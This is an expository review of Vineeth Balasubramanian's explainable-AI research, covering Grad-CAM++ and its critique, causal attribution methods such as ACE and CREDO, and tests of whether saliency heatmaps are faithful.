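# Vineeth N Balasubramanian on what explanation methods can and cannot show

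## 2017 to 2018: Heatmap explanations and Grad-CAM++

Vineeth N Balasubramanian is a computer scientist who works on deep learning, computer vision and explainable AI, which tries to give people reasons for a machine-learning model's outputs. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he joined the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Hyderabad in 2013 and became a full professor there in October 2023. He has also been a principal researcher at Microsoft Research India since October 2024 and a co-founder of Avartan Labs in Hyderabad since June 2025. He currently works on multimodal foundation models (large models that handle images as well as text) and models that reason at length before they answer, according to his Microsoft staff page, *Vineeth N Balasubramanian*.

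His best-known contribution to explainable AI is Grad-CAM++, a 2017 method that highlights the parts of an image that mattered to a neural network's decision. It was the third in a short series of such methods, and understanding each one requires knowing the one before it.

### From a class score to a heatmap

A convolutional neural network turns an image into a set of scores in stages called layers. In a convolutional layer, small grids of numbers called filters slide across the input. At each position, a filter produces one number, its activation, which is large where the input matches the filter's pattern. A filter's activations, arranged by position, form a feature map, which shows where in the image the pattern occurs. Filters in the late layers tend to respond to parts of objects, and their maps are coarse. In VGG-16, a standard image classifier of the period, the last maps measure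 14 by 14 positions. The network uses these maps to compute a class score for every category on its list, and a final function, softmax, converts the scores into probabilities, which are the network's confidence in each class.

The gradient of the "dog" score with respect to one activation is the rate at which the score rises as that activation rises. If the gradient is 0.5, adding 0.01 to the activation adds about 0.005 to the score. Backpropagation, which is also used to train these networks, computes the gradients for all activations in a single backward pass, so obtaining them takes very little computation.

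Grad-CAM++ and its relatives use these quantities to give post-hoc explanations, which come from a separate method applied to an already trained model. They produce an attribution, a score for how much each input feature contributed to the output. An image's attribution is usually shown as a saliency map, a heatmap over the pixels or regions. Whether to believe the map depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the model computed, regardless of whether people find it convincing.

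This line of work begins with class activation mapping, or CAM, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. They took existing networks and removed the dense layers between the last feature maps and the class scores. Instead, they averaged each feature map to a single number and made the class score a weighted sum of those averages. In such a network, the score is a sum over feature maps of a sum over positions. Swapping the order of the sums gives the attribution, which is how much each position added to the score.

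Zhou and colleagues had to modify the networks and retrain them on 1.3 million images, and most lost one or two percentage points of accuracy. The resulting explanations describe the modified networks rather than the originals.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for retraining. CAM reads the weight of each feature map from the network's last layer, and Grad-CAM estimates it from gradients, which exist in any network of this type. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $y^c$ for the score of class $c$, and $Z$ for the number of positions in the map. The weight is the average gradient over the map:

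$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The heatmap is then the weighted sum of the feature maps with negative values set to zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM in a network with CAM's structure. In other networks, each Grad-CAM weight is only a linear approximation to everything that happens after the chosen layer.

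An older technique, guided backpropagation, also used gradients, but it carried them all the way back to the pixels and discarded negative ones on the way. Its pictures are sharp but nearly identical for every class, so for a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" and "dog" pictures look alike. Selvaraju and colleagues asked 43 online workers which of two objects a visualisation was meant to depict. The workers were right 44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by the Grad-CAM map.

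### What Grad-CAM++ changed

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017), with Balasubramanian as last author, addresses a weakness in Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients. A feature map that responds to a small object has few active positions, so the average gradient over the whole map is small and the object fades from the heatmap.

In the Grad-CAM++ paper's example, each feature map has 80 positions. One map responds to a large dog that covers 15 positions and another to a small dog that covers 2. Each map's activations and gradients are 1 on its dog and 0 elsewhere, so the score is equally sensitive to every active position. Grad-CAM gives the large dog's map a weight of 15/80, or 0.19, and the small dog's map 2/80, or 0.025. The small dog appears 7.5 times fainter only because it is smaller.

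Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum in which each position has its own coefficient $\alpha$, and in which only positive gradients count:

$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,j}\alpha^{kc}_{ij}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)$$

If the coefficients are 1/15 at each position of the large dog and 1/2 at each position of the small one, both maps receive a weight of 1 and both dogs come out equally bright. That is how Chattopadhyay and colleagues present the idea. For real networks they need a general rule for $\alpha$, and they get one by demanding, as in CAM, that the weighted feature maps add up to the class score, and then differentiating that condition twice. If the class score is the exponential of $S^c$, the network's output before softmax, and $g$ stands for the gradient of $S^c$ at position $(i,j)$, the rule is

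$$\alpha^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{g^2}{2g^2 + g^3\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $g^2$ simplifies the fraction to $1/(2 + g\sum A)$. For the two dogs, this general rule gives 15/17 for the large one and 2/4 for the small one. The gap shrinks from a factor of 7.5 to about 1.8, a weaker correction than the illustration suggests.

### The tests

Most of the evidence in the paper comes from masking. The researchers multiplied each image by its heatmap, which darkens regions with low heatmap values, and fed the result back to the network. They summarised the results with three metrics. Average drop is the mean percentage by which confidence in the class fell, with rises counted as zero. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6, for example, is a drop of 25%. Increase in confidence is the share of images for which confidence was higher on the masked version than on the original, as can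 happen when the mask hides a distracting background. The win rate is the share of images on which one method's map caused the smaller fall in confidence.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran this with VGG-16 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and on PASCAL VOC 2007, a smaller set in which pictures often contain several objects.

| Measure | Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
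| ImageNet: average drop (lower is better) | 36.84% | 46.56% |
| ImageNet: increase in confidence (higher is better) | 17.05% | 13.42% |
| VOC 2007: average drop (lower is better) | 19.53% | 28.54% |
| VOC 2007: increase in confidence (higher is better) | 18.96% | 21.43% |

Grad-CAM++ also won on about 71% of the ImageNet images and 61% of the VOC ones. The exception is the last row of the table, where Grad-CAM does better on VOC, even though VOC has more objects per picture and one would expect Grad-CAM++ to gain most there. All three numbers measure only whether the highlighted region is enough for the network to keep its prediction, and later studies found reasons to doubt that confidence after masking tracks faithfulness.

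A separate test on VOC 2012 measured localisation, or how well the heatmap covers the object. The researchers kept only the pixels above a brightness threshold. They then divided the highlighted area inside the human-drawn box around the object by the area of the box plus any highlighted area outside it, so a perfect fit scores 1. With no threshold the methods scored almost the same, 0.34 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.33 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.38 against Grad-CAM's 0.28 at a threshold of 0.25, and 0.28 against 0.16 at 0.5, so the brightest part of its map covers more of the object.

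A heatmap that covers the object is useful for finding it, but is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a network need not rely on the object. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on images from a search engine, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM maps showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. The maps were valuable because they highlighted those regions instead of the ones a sensible person would have marked. Training on a more balanced set raised the network's accuracy on a balanced test from 82% to 90%.

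The last of the main tests was a human trust study. Thirteen people with no background in deep learning saw both methods' maps for 250 ImageNet images, 50 from each of the five classes on which VGG-16 performed best. They knew the class but not which method had made each map, and chose the map that described the object better or answered "same". Each image was worth one point, split according to the votes. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points, Grad-CAM 56.42, and "same" 83.89.

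Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe this as a measure of trust in the model. But there was no correct answer to check the participants' choices against, so a map that traced every dog well would have won even if the network had relied on the grass. The trust study in the original Grad-CAM paper was better designed in this respect because its question had a correct answer. In that study, 54 workers compared explanations from two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, on images that both had classified correctly, and rated which network seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour VGG-16, the workers gave it a score of 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

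### The objection of Lerma and Lucas

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, argue that the derivation of the coefficients $\alpha$ fails and that the coefficients make little difference in practice.

Lerma and Lucas seem to be right about the derivation. The condition that defines the coefficients gives one equation per class for a very large number of unknowns, so it has infinitely many solutions, and differentiating cannot single one out. The derivation also treats the coefficients as constants, although they depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides and concluding that $\alpha = 2x$, when the answer is $x$. Even with the coefficients held constant, the derivative is missing some terms.

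Lerma and Lucas point out that when $g\sum A$ is small compared with 2, every coefficient in the simplified form, $1/(2 + g\sum A)$, is close to one half. Rescaling the heatmap to run from 0 to 1 removes a constant factor, which leaves Grad-CAM with its negative gradients removed. They call this variant Grad-CAM+ and had already come across it in existing software. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, they found $g\sum A$ mostly between −0.2 and 0.15 for a sample image, and coefficients clustered around one half across 10,000 images.

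In the example of the two dogs, gradients of 1 make $g\sum A$ 15 for the large dog and 2 for the small one, far outside the range in VGG-16. Dividing all the gradients by 100 reduces the large dog's value to 0.15, which is typical of the real network. The coefficients are then 0.47 and 0.50, so the correction for small objects nearly disappears, and the small dog is again about 7 times fainter than the large one, almost exactly as in Grad-CAM.

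Lerma and Lucas note that the Grad-CAM++ derivation allows any score of the form $\exp(\lambda S^c)$ with a positive constant $\lambda$, which turns the denominator into $2 + \lambda g\sum A$. Setting $\lambda$ to 100 in the rescaled example restores the original coefficients. How strongly the method corrects for size therefore depends on a free constant, which the Grad-CAM++ paper fixed at 1 without giving a reason that would exclude other values.

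Lerma and Lucas also observed coefficients as extreme as −1,398,101 and 559,241, and call the computation numerically unstable. This complaint has less force because the extreme values never reach the heatmap. The denominator gets near zero only if $g\sum A$ is near −2. Activations that have passed through a ReLU are never negative, so this requires a negative gradient, and the weight formula multiplies the coefficient at any such position by zero. The extreme values would reach the heatmap in a version of Grad-CAM++ that kept negative gradients. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested such a version and saw performance fall sharply. Lerma and Lucas cite this result as support for their view that positive gradients account for Grad-CAM++'s performance, but some of the fall may come from the extreme coefficients.

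Their direct comparison is better evidence. For 4,219 images that VGG-16 classified correctly with a confidence above 0.5, they masked each image with each method's heatmap and calculated the geometric mean of the ratios between the resulting confidences. Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM by a factor of 1.24, Grad-CAM+ beat Grad-CAM by 1.16, and Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM+ by 1.06. These figures use gradients of the score before softmax, as Grad-CAM++ does. The last factor falls to 1.01 with gradients taken after softmax. "Equivalent" is therefore a little strong for the original version of the method, especially since the two often differed by a factor of around 1.5 in either direction on single images. But Grad-CAM+, which drops the coefficients, keeps roughly two thirds of the gain over Grad-CAM.

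All of these findings come from one network, and Lerma and Lucas leave other networks and datasets to future work. They also had an interest in the outcome, because they proposed their own heatmap method the same month in *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022). Chattopadhyay and colleagues appear never to have published a reply.

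The objection has also had little effect on users of Grad-CAM++. *MalariAI* (2026) applies the method to blood smears and still justifies the choice by the second- and third-order gradient terms that supposedly weight each location more accurately. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) uses Grad-CAM++ as a baseline and adopts average drop and increase in confidence as tests of faithfulness.

On newer networks the ranking is sometimes reversed. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of plant disease, the average drop was 41.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.6% for Grad-CAM++. The gap was wider in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), at 53.71% for Grad-CAM and 97.40% for Grad-CAM++. That paper's explanation is that the Grad-CAM++ maps closely follow the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps spread over the whole hand and beyond it. If so, the tighter map scored worse because it left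 less of the picture visible, and average drop partly measures the size of the highlighted area. The original result on VGG-16, where Grad-CAM++ had the broader maps, could be explained the same way.

### The 2018 talk

Balasubramanian discussed why explanations matter in a talk at the Anthill Inside conference on 25 July 2018. He begins the slides, *Going beyond what and asking why* (2018), by conceding that much of machine learning does not need explanations. His example is a film recommendation. A bad one loses the viewer 500 rupees and three hours. When errors do so little harm, accuracy is what counts, and nobody needs to know why the system chose the film as long as revenue holds up. He puts product recommendation, judging the sentiment of a tweet and naming the objects in an image in the same group.

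Balasubramanian considers medical diagnosis, financial modelling and decision support in an aircraft cockpit different because a single bad decision can have serious consequences and accuracy is no longer the only objective. According to the slides, such uses need, among other things, a rationale that people can understand, grounds for trust, compliance with ethical principles, and more control. They differ in the consequences of an error more than in the technical task, since a network that finds a tumour in a scan is also naming an object in an image. This explains why people need reasons for a decision, but not whether a heatmap can provide them. A doctor who sees the right patch of a scan highlighted still does not know what about the patch led to the diagnosis.

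He named specific limits of the existing tools. Guided backpropagation has "no class specificity", CAM requires retraining, and Grad-CAM "struggles when there are multiple occurrences of the same class" and sometimes covers only part of an object. He then presented Grad-CAM++ as the answer to Grad-CAM's problems. In the abstract he had submitted in April, he credited it with superior performance on scenes with several objects and with "more holistic visual explanations". The slide that introduces the method, though, starts with the idea that only the positive gradients at each location contribute to a feature map's importance for a class. Lerma and Lucas later attributed most of the improvement to this idea. In the same slides, he announced work on causal attribution in neural networks and ended with a list of open questions, including how to evaluate an explanation at all.

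## 2018 to 2023: The case for causal explanations

The work on causal attribution that Balasubramanian announced in 2018 became a main theme of his later talks. In *Causal Perspectives in Explaining Neural Network Models*, the slides of a talk at a workshop in Banff, Balasubramanian (2022) calls attribution "inherently a causal question" and faults the two main families of methods for not treating it as one. He labels gradient-based methods, which include Grad-CAM++, "Not a causal analysis". Surrogate methods, which he calls "correlation-based again", fit a simple model, such as a linear regression, to the network's outputs and use that model's weights to explain the network.

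Balasubramanian (2023) repeats both verdicts in *Causality in Explainable AI*, slides for a talk at the research institute NISER in Bhubaneswar. He adds a practical reason: "Actionable and useful explanations are causal ones." A model that fits the correlations in one dataset perfectly may fail when conditions change. Data alone may also not be enough to make a decision. In his example of two Covid-19 vaccines given to mild and severe cases, the better choice depends on what caused what.

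Two variables can correlate without either causing the other if a third variable, called a confounder, influences both. Low air pressure brings rain and also moves the needle of a barometer, so the needle predicts rain, but pushing the needle down by hand does not make it rain. Pushing the needle is an intervention, which means setting a variable to a value from outside rather than observing that it has that value. An intervention that sets x to a is written do(x = a).

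By this definition, a gradient does describe an intervention, because it gives the change in the output when someone nudges one input and holds the others fixed. Balasubramanian accepts this a few slides later in the Banff talk, where he describes gradient-based methods as "special cases of Individual Causal Effect", the change in the output for one example when one input takes a new value. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind this part of the talk, also makes both statements.

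A narrower complaint about gradients still holds, because a gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change to a single example. It can be zero where the network's response has levelled off, even if the input brought the output to that level, and it doesn't measure the input's overall influence. The complaint about surrogates is also overstated. LIME, a widely used surrogate method, fits a regression to copies of an example that it has itself altered. When the analyst sets the inputs at random, the regression estimates the effects of interventions on the network, much as an experiment would, although a straight line may fit the network badly.

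### Average causal effect

Chattopadhyay and colleagues, with Balasubramanian as last author, replace the individual effect with an average. They treat the network as a structural causal model, a set of variables with a function for each that says how its causes determine it. Any feedforward network qualifies, because each neuron's activation is a function of the layer below. Substituting these functions into one another removes the hidden layers and leaves the output as a function of the inputs, $y = f(x_1,\dots,x_k)$. An intervention on $x_i$ replaces whatever normally determines that input with a constant $\alpha$. The average causal effect, or ACE, is

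$$\mathrm{ACE}^{y}_{do(x_i=\alpha)} = E[y \mid do(x_i=\alpha)] - \mathrm{baseline}_i$$

The first term is the average output when the researcher sets $x_i$ to $\alpha$ and lets the other inputs vary as they do in the data. The baseline is the average of that term over all values in the input's range, each counted equally. If a network computes $y = 3x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, the baseline is 1.5, and the ACE runs from −1.5 at $x = 0$ to 1.5 at $x = 1$. If changing an input doesn't change the average output, its ACE is 0 at every value.

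Chattopadhyay and colleagues motivate the averaging with the function $y = ab$. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a reference input, here $a = b = 2$, to the actual one. It gives $a = 3$ a score of about 3.5 when $b$ is 5 and about 51 when $b$ is 100. They call this misleading because $a$ has the same value in both cases, and ACE gives it the same score in both. But raising $a$ from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output in the first case and 100 in the second. Averaging can also hide an effect completely. If $b$ is −1 half the time and 1 the other half, the ACE of $a$ is zero, although changing $a$ always changes the output.

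Computing the first term directly would mean running the network on the whole training set for every value of $\alpha$. The researchers avoid this with a second-order Taylor approximation, which estimates a function near a point from its value, slopes and curvature there. The point is $\mu$, the vector of average inputs with $\alpha$ in position $i$. Deviations from an average cancel out, so the slope terms disappear and leave

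$$E[y \mid do(x_i=\alpha)] \approx f(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla^2 f(\mu)\,C\big)$$

Here $C$ contains the covariances of the inputs, which measure how they vary together. Its entries for $x_i$ are zero because the intervention holds $x_i$ fixed. The last term multiplies each second derivative of the network by the matching covariance, adds up the products and halves the sum. A shortcut that avoids computing all the second derivatives cut the time per calculation from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds on a network for handwritten digits. Fitting a polynomial to the results for several values of $\alpha$ then gives a curve for each input, which is used to calculate the baseline.

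The approximation assumes a smooth network, but the paper's first experiment uses ReLUs, which are made of two straight pieces. Their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the covariances affect the result only if the final layer adds curvature. Otherwise, the method computes the network's output for an average example with one input changed.

Using the means and covariances of the training data also requires that changing one input does not change the others. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore assume that inputs do not cause one another, though a hidden common cause may influence several. This assumption holds for images, where someone can paint over a patch without changing the neighbouring pixels, but often fails for medical records, where weight, for example, affects blood pressure. It also fails in recurrent networks that feed each output back in as the next input. For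 these, the researchers rerun the network with the altered value and recalculate the means and covariances.

### The experiments

The most informative test used simulated sequences in which only the first three numbers determined the class. A small recurrent network classified 98.94% of them correctly. For a test sequence, ACE gave the first three numbers scores of 0.48, 0.72 and 0, while Integrated Gradients gave 0.51, 0.28 and 0.2. ACE's zero was correct for the network, which had learned to ignore the third number even though that number helped determine the class. Replacing the third number with noise changed none of the predictions for a million sequences.

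The same check gives less support to the other two scores. ACE had ranked the second number above the first, but noise in the first changed 1,956 predictions and noise in the second changed only 9. Average test error was almost equal for the two, at 0.01068 and 0.01072. A map for a single sequence need not match the totals for a million, but the test clearly supports ACE only on the third number.

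On Iris, a dataset of measurements from three species of flower, small petals counted towards *setosa*, medium ones towards *versicolor* and large ones towards *virginica*. A decision tree trained separately on the same data assigned each species by petal width, in ranges where the ACE for that species was strongly positive. The Banff slides present this match with an exclamation mark. It shows that the ACE curves are plausible and that both models picked up a strong pattern in the data. It does not show that the network relied on the same measurement as the tree, because petal length and width rise together and the network could have used either. It also does not show that petal width causes anything in nature, because a flower's species determines its petals, and trimming them would not change the species.

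The researchers trained a recurrent network on NASA data to predict aircraft trajectories. In one abnormal landing, the runway was slippery and the pilot could not brake in time. ACE traced the predicted sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown to acceleration, pitch and roll in the preceding seven seconds, which agreed with the flight recorder report. ACE found no such pattern in a normal flight, and Integrated Gradients did not clearly distinguish the two flights. The test compared only two flights, and the report describes what happened to the aircraft, which may not be what the network used to make its prediction.

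A final experiment tested ACE on a network where the correct answer was known. The network generates images of digits from a set of controls, and ACE correctly linked each digit's control to the pixels where that digit appears.

### The model's output and the real outcome

ACE measures how a model's output changes when someone changes an input. A doctor usually wants to know what will happen to the patient when someone changes the real variable that the input represents. The two answers can be very different, as an invented example shows.

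Let $b$ be a patient's body mass index (BMI) and $e$ unrelated noise, both with variance 1. Blood pressure is $b + e$ and heart risk is $2b$, so BMI is a confounder and blood pressure has no effect on risk. A linear model given only blood pressure learns a slope of 1, which is the covariance of blood pressure and risk (2) divided by the variance of blood pressure (2). Raising the model's input by one unit therefore raises its output by 1, even though raising the patient's blood pressure would not change the risk. ACE correctly gives a slope of 1 for this model, but it cannot show that the real effect is zero because it measures only how the input affects the model's output.

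Balasubramanian uses nearly the same example to argue for causal explanations. In the NISER slides, a network predicts heart disease from high blood pressure, and he asks whether an explanation would help if BMI were a confounder. In his 2022 article in Communications of the ACM, *Toward Explainable Deep Learning*, he writes that hypertension may correlate with a high risk of a cardiac event but "may not be causal by itself". Both times he then offers ACE, which would not detect the confounder. In the article, he describes ACE more carefully, as help in understanding "the causal relationships a DL model has learned".

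The example is also a poor one medically. In *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (2021), Adler, Agodoa and colleagues pooled 48 randomised trials with 344,716 participants. Lowering systolic pressure, the higher number in a reading, by 5 mm Hg reduced major cardiovascular events by about 10% and ischaemic heart disease by 8%. In the 19 studies with heart attack data in *Effect of intensive versus standard blood pressure control on cardiovascular outcomes* (2026), intensive treatment reduced heart attacks by 17% compared with standard treatment. Such trials assign treatment at random, so differences in BMI or diet cannot explain these results.

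Confounding can still exaggerate a real effect. If risk in the invented example were $2b$ plus blood pressure, the model would learn a slope of 2 for blood pressure, while the true effect would be 1.

### Training with causal knowledge

Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, with Balasubramanian as a co-author, separate the two questions explicitly. They point out that an input can affect the prediction without affecting the real outcome. Their method, CREDO, tries to bring the two effects into line during training. An expert supplies a prior, a known property of the real effect, for example that it is zero or always increasing. For an input $x_i$ whose effect should follow a curve $g$, training minimises

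$$\text{prediction error} + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max\Big(0,\ \Big|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x^j) - g'(x_i^j)\Big| - \varepsilon\Big)$$

The second term penalises the network whenever its gradient differs from the slope of the expert's curve by more than a margin $\varepsilon$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Kancheti and colleagues prove that the gradient, averaged over the other inputs, is the slope of the input's average direct causal effect. Balasubramanian thus presented gradients as a way to control causal effects in the same Banff talk where he labelled them "Not a causal analysis".

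A direct effect is the effect an input has when the other inputs stay fixed, and CREDO can control it using only the prior. A total effect also includes what passes through other inputs. For instance, owning a dog may lower a person's BMI by making them walk more. To control total effects, the researchers must know which inputs lie on the path and how they respond to the first input, and must assume that no unobserved confounder links them to it.

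The table gives results for direct effects. The error is the typical distance between the effect that the network learned and the expert's curve.

| Prediction task and input | Error, ordinary training | Error, CREDO | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, CREDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grape yield (simulated): potassium | 0.216 | 0.000 | 82.95% | 82.60% |
| Grape yield (simulated): acid | 0.600 | 0.064 | 82.95% | 82.60% |
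| Reoffending: African American | 0.055 | 0.016 | 67.90% | 67.09% |
| Boston house prices: number of rooms | 0.994 | 0.036 | 88.2% | 85.3% |

The drop in error is partly built in, because CREDO trains the network to follow the same curve used in the test. The researchers know the true effect only for the simulated data, and they derived the prior from the equations that generated that data. For the real datasets, an expert supplied the curve's general shape, and the researchers chose the exact curve based on accuracy on held-out data. Performance on noisy inputs is more independent evidence. On a car-mileage task, CREDO raised accuracy from 68.35% to 79.74% with strong noise but lowered it from 86.07% to 84.80% with weak noise.

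Kancheti and colleagues assume that the expert is right. In the first version of the invented example, a correct prior of zero would stop the model's output from varying with blood pressure, leaving the model with no predictive power unless it also received BMI. In real medicine, that prior would be wrong, and an expert who believed the hypertension example would train a medical error into the model.

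*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, including Balasubramanian, 2023) covers effects that one input has on the output through other inputs. An ordinary network has no connections between its inputs, so these indirect effects are zero by construction. Reddy and colleagues add connections that follow a causal graph, a diagram of which variables cause which. If socioeconomic status affects education and education affects income, researchers can then attribute part of the network's income prediction to status acting through education.

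Each round of training has two phases. In the first, the researchers freeze the new connections and train the rest of the network on the actual data. In the second, they replace every input that has causes with a value computed from those causes, train the whole network, and penalise differences between the computed and real values. The method needs at least part of the causal graph and assumes no hidden confounders, so it does not apply to the blood pressure example, in which BMI is not an input to the model.

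On simulated data, the average error for total effects was 0.06, against 0.08 for both ACE and CREDO. Removing the added connections raised the error to 0.08, which suggests that the connections account for the gain. The results for indirect effects, the paper's main subject, are weaker. The average error was 1.67, against 1.72 for a rival method, causal Shapley values, and the rival did slightly better on a second measure of distance, at 2.80 against 2.86. One input in the simulation acts only through others, so its total and indirect effects are the same, yet the error is 0.04 for the total effect and 3.09 for the indirect effect. The two sets of results may use different scales.

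The causal graph is another weak point in the test on car mileage. Reddy and colleagues drew it from domain knowledge and checked its arrows by asking GPT-3.5. The average error fell from 0.09 with ACE to 0.07, but the "true" effects used to calculate the error depend on the same graph.

### Which input gets the credit

Researchers outside Balasubramanian's group disagree about whether an explanation of a model should include relations between real-world variables. According to Reddy and colleagues, Janzing, Minorics and Bloebaum argued in 2020 that explanations of an ordinary network should treat its inputs as independent, because the network contains no causal links between them. This supports the assumption behind ACE, as long as the question is about the model. Heskes and colleagues took the opposite view the same year with causal Shapley values. A Shapley value averages what an input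 adds over every possible order of introducing the inputs. In the causal version, setting one input also changes the inputs it causes in the real world.

*On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) proposes a third way to divide credit among a network's inputs. It measures how much of the variation in the output starts with each input, leaving out variation that the input inherits from its own causes. The paper compares this to a relay race in which the second runner receives the baton late and hands it on even later. The second runner's intrinsic contribution is only the extra delay.

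The three methods give different results in another invented example. Suppose that salt intake completely determines blood pressure, and that a model receives both but outputs only the blood pressure. Treating the inputs as independent gives all the credit to blood pressure, the only input the model uses. Causal Shapley values split the credit equally. The intrinsic measure gives it all to salt, because blood pressure adds no variation of its own. Each result is correct for what its method measures, but only the first describes the model alone.

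Saha and colleagues' method also needs a causal graph without hidden confounders. They test their scores by setting the inputs rated unimportant to zero and measuring how much the output changes; a smaller change is better. Their method scored 2.52 on car mileage, against 2.72 for the best alternative, and about 5.2 against 5.5 on reoffending data. On simulated data it tied with nearly all the others. They did not include ACE in the comparison, and the test measures only the model's behaviour, so it cannot check the causal graph. They also count it as a success that an input affecting the output only through other inputs received almost no credit. By the logic of the relay race, such an input should still receive credit for any variation it starts.

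In the 2022 article, Balasubramanian left open whether explanations should always be causal or whether correlation has "its place in input-output attribution." Correlation has a place in the first invented example, where blood pressure accounts for half of the variation in risk even though lowering it would help nobody. A high reading would justify sending a patient for more tests, but not prescribing a drug to lower it.

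## 2018 to 2024: Testing whether heatmaps are faithful and stable

No one can directly check which parts of an image a trained network relied on, so tests of a heatmap's faithfulness must use a substitute, such as the network's confidence after parts of the image are masked or a viewer's opinion of the heatmap.

Balasubramanian has treated evaluation as an unsolved problem for years. His 2018 and 2023 slides both close with a list of open questions that includes "How to evaluate explainable systems?" The rest of the list changed little. He dropped a question about which data and problems suit explainable systems and added one about combining neural networks with symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules.

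In *Toward Explainable Deep Learning*, Balasubramanian asks how one can "truly evaluate" explanations and whether they come with theoretical guarantees. He suggests treating explainability as part of the human-machine interface and writing standards for what users require, so that the outcome can be measured. Such standards could show whether an explanation helps a regulator or a data scientist, but not whether it is faithful, since faithfulness doesn't depend on what users think of a heatmap.

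### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested saliency maps by replacing a network's weights with random numbers. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that reflects what the original network learned should change after the replacement.

They took Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and randomised its weights in 17 steps from the output back to the input, comparing the new maps with the originals as they went. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels of two small image datasets and trained networks to memorise them. These networks got over 95% of the training images right but did no better than chance on new ones. Their maps should differ from those of networks trained on the true labels.

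Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps barely changed however many layers the researchers randomised. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomisation, but the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately.

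This weakens the Grad-CAM paper's trust study, which used the two methods that failed. The study compared two networks with different architectures, and Adebayo and colleagues point out that a map can reflect a network's architecture without reflecting its learned weights.

Grad-CAM passed the test, but by one similarity measure, which compares the local structure of two pictures, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation.

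Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM++, which may not do as well as Grad-CAM because its weights are never negative. Randomising only the layers after the last feature maps leaves the maps unchanged and gives each one a random positive weight. With hundreds of maps, the differences between the weights largely average out, and the heatmap approaches a plain sum of the maps, which is bright wherever the network responds to anything. Grad-CAM's weights can be positive or negative, so randomising them should disturb its heatmap more.

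The test's result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a version with several objects in each image, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version, highlighting the relevant object in trained networks and giving visibly different maps for random ones. Failing the original test is therefore a reason to doubt a method, but it doesn't prove that the method's maps never depend on the model.

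### Fake-CAM

The tests in the Grad-CAM++ paper measured how much confidence the network kept after masking. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, showed that a useless map can easily win such tests. Their "Fake-CAM" is a heatmap that is 1 everywhere except in the top-left corner, where it is 0. Masking an image with it barely changes the image, so the network keeps its confidence.

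They compared it with real methods on six networks and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. These are the results for VGG-16:

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Fake-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop (lower is better) | 66.42 | 32.88 | 0.15 |
| Increase in confidence (higher is better) | 5.92 | 20.10 | 45.51 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 11.12 | 8.82 | 32.87 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 19.56 | 36.60 | 35.70 |
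| ADCC (higher is better) | 53.52 | 75.65 | 0.01 |

Fake-CAM had the lowest average drop on every network. Poppi and colleagues write that it also had the highest increase in confidence on every network, but their results contain exceptions. On ResNeXt-101, for example, Grad-CAM++ scored 42.63 and Fake-CAM 42.43.

Grad-CAM++ highlighted more of the image than Grad-CAM on all six networks, and about twice as much on ResNet-50. This supports the suspicion that the original advantage of Grad-CAM++ came partly from its broader maps.

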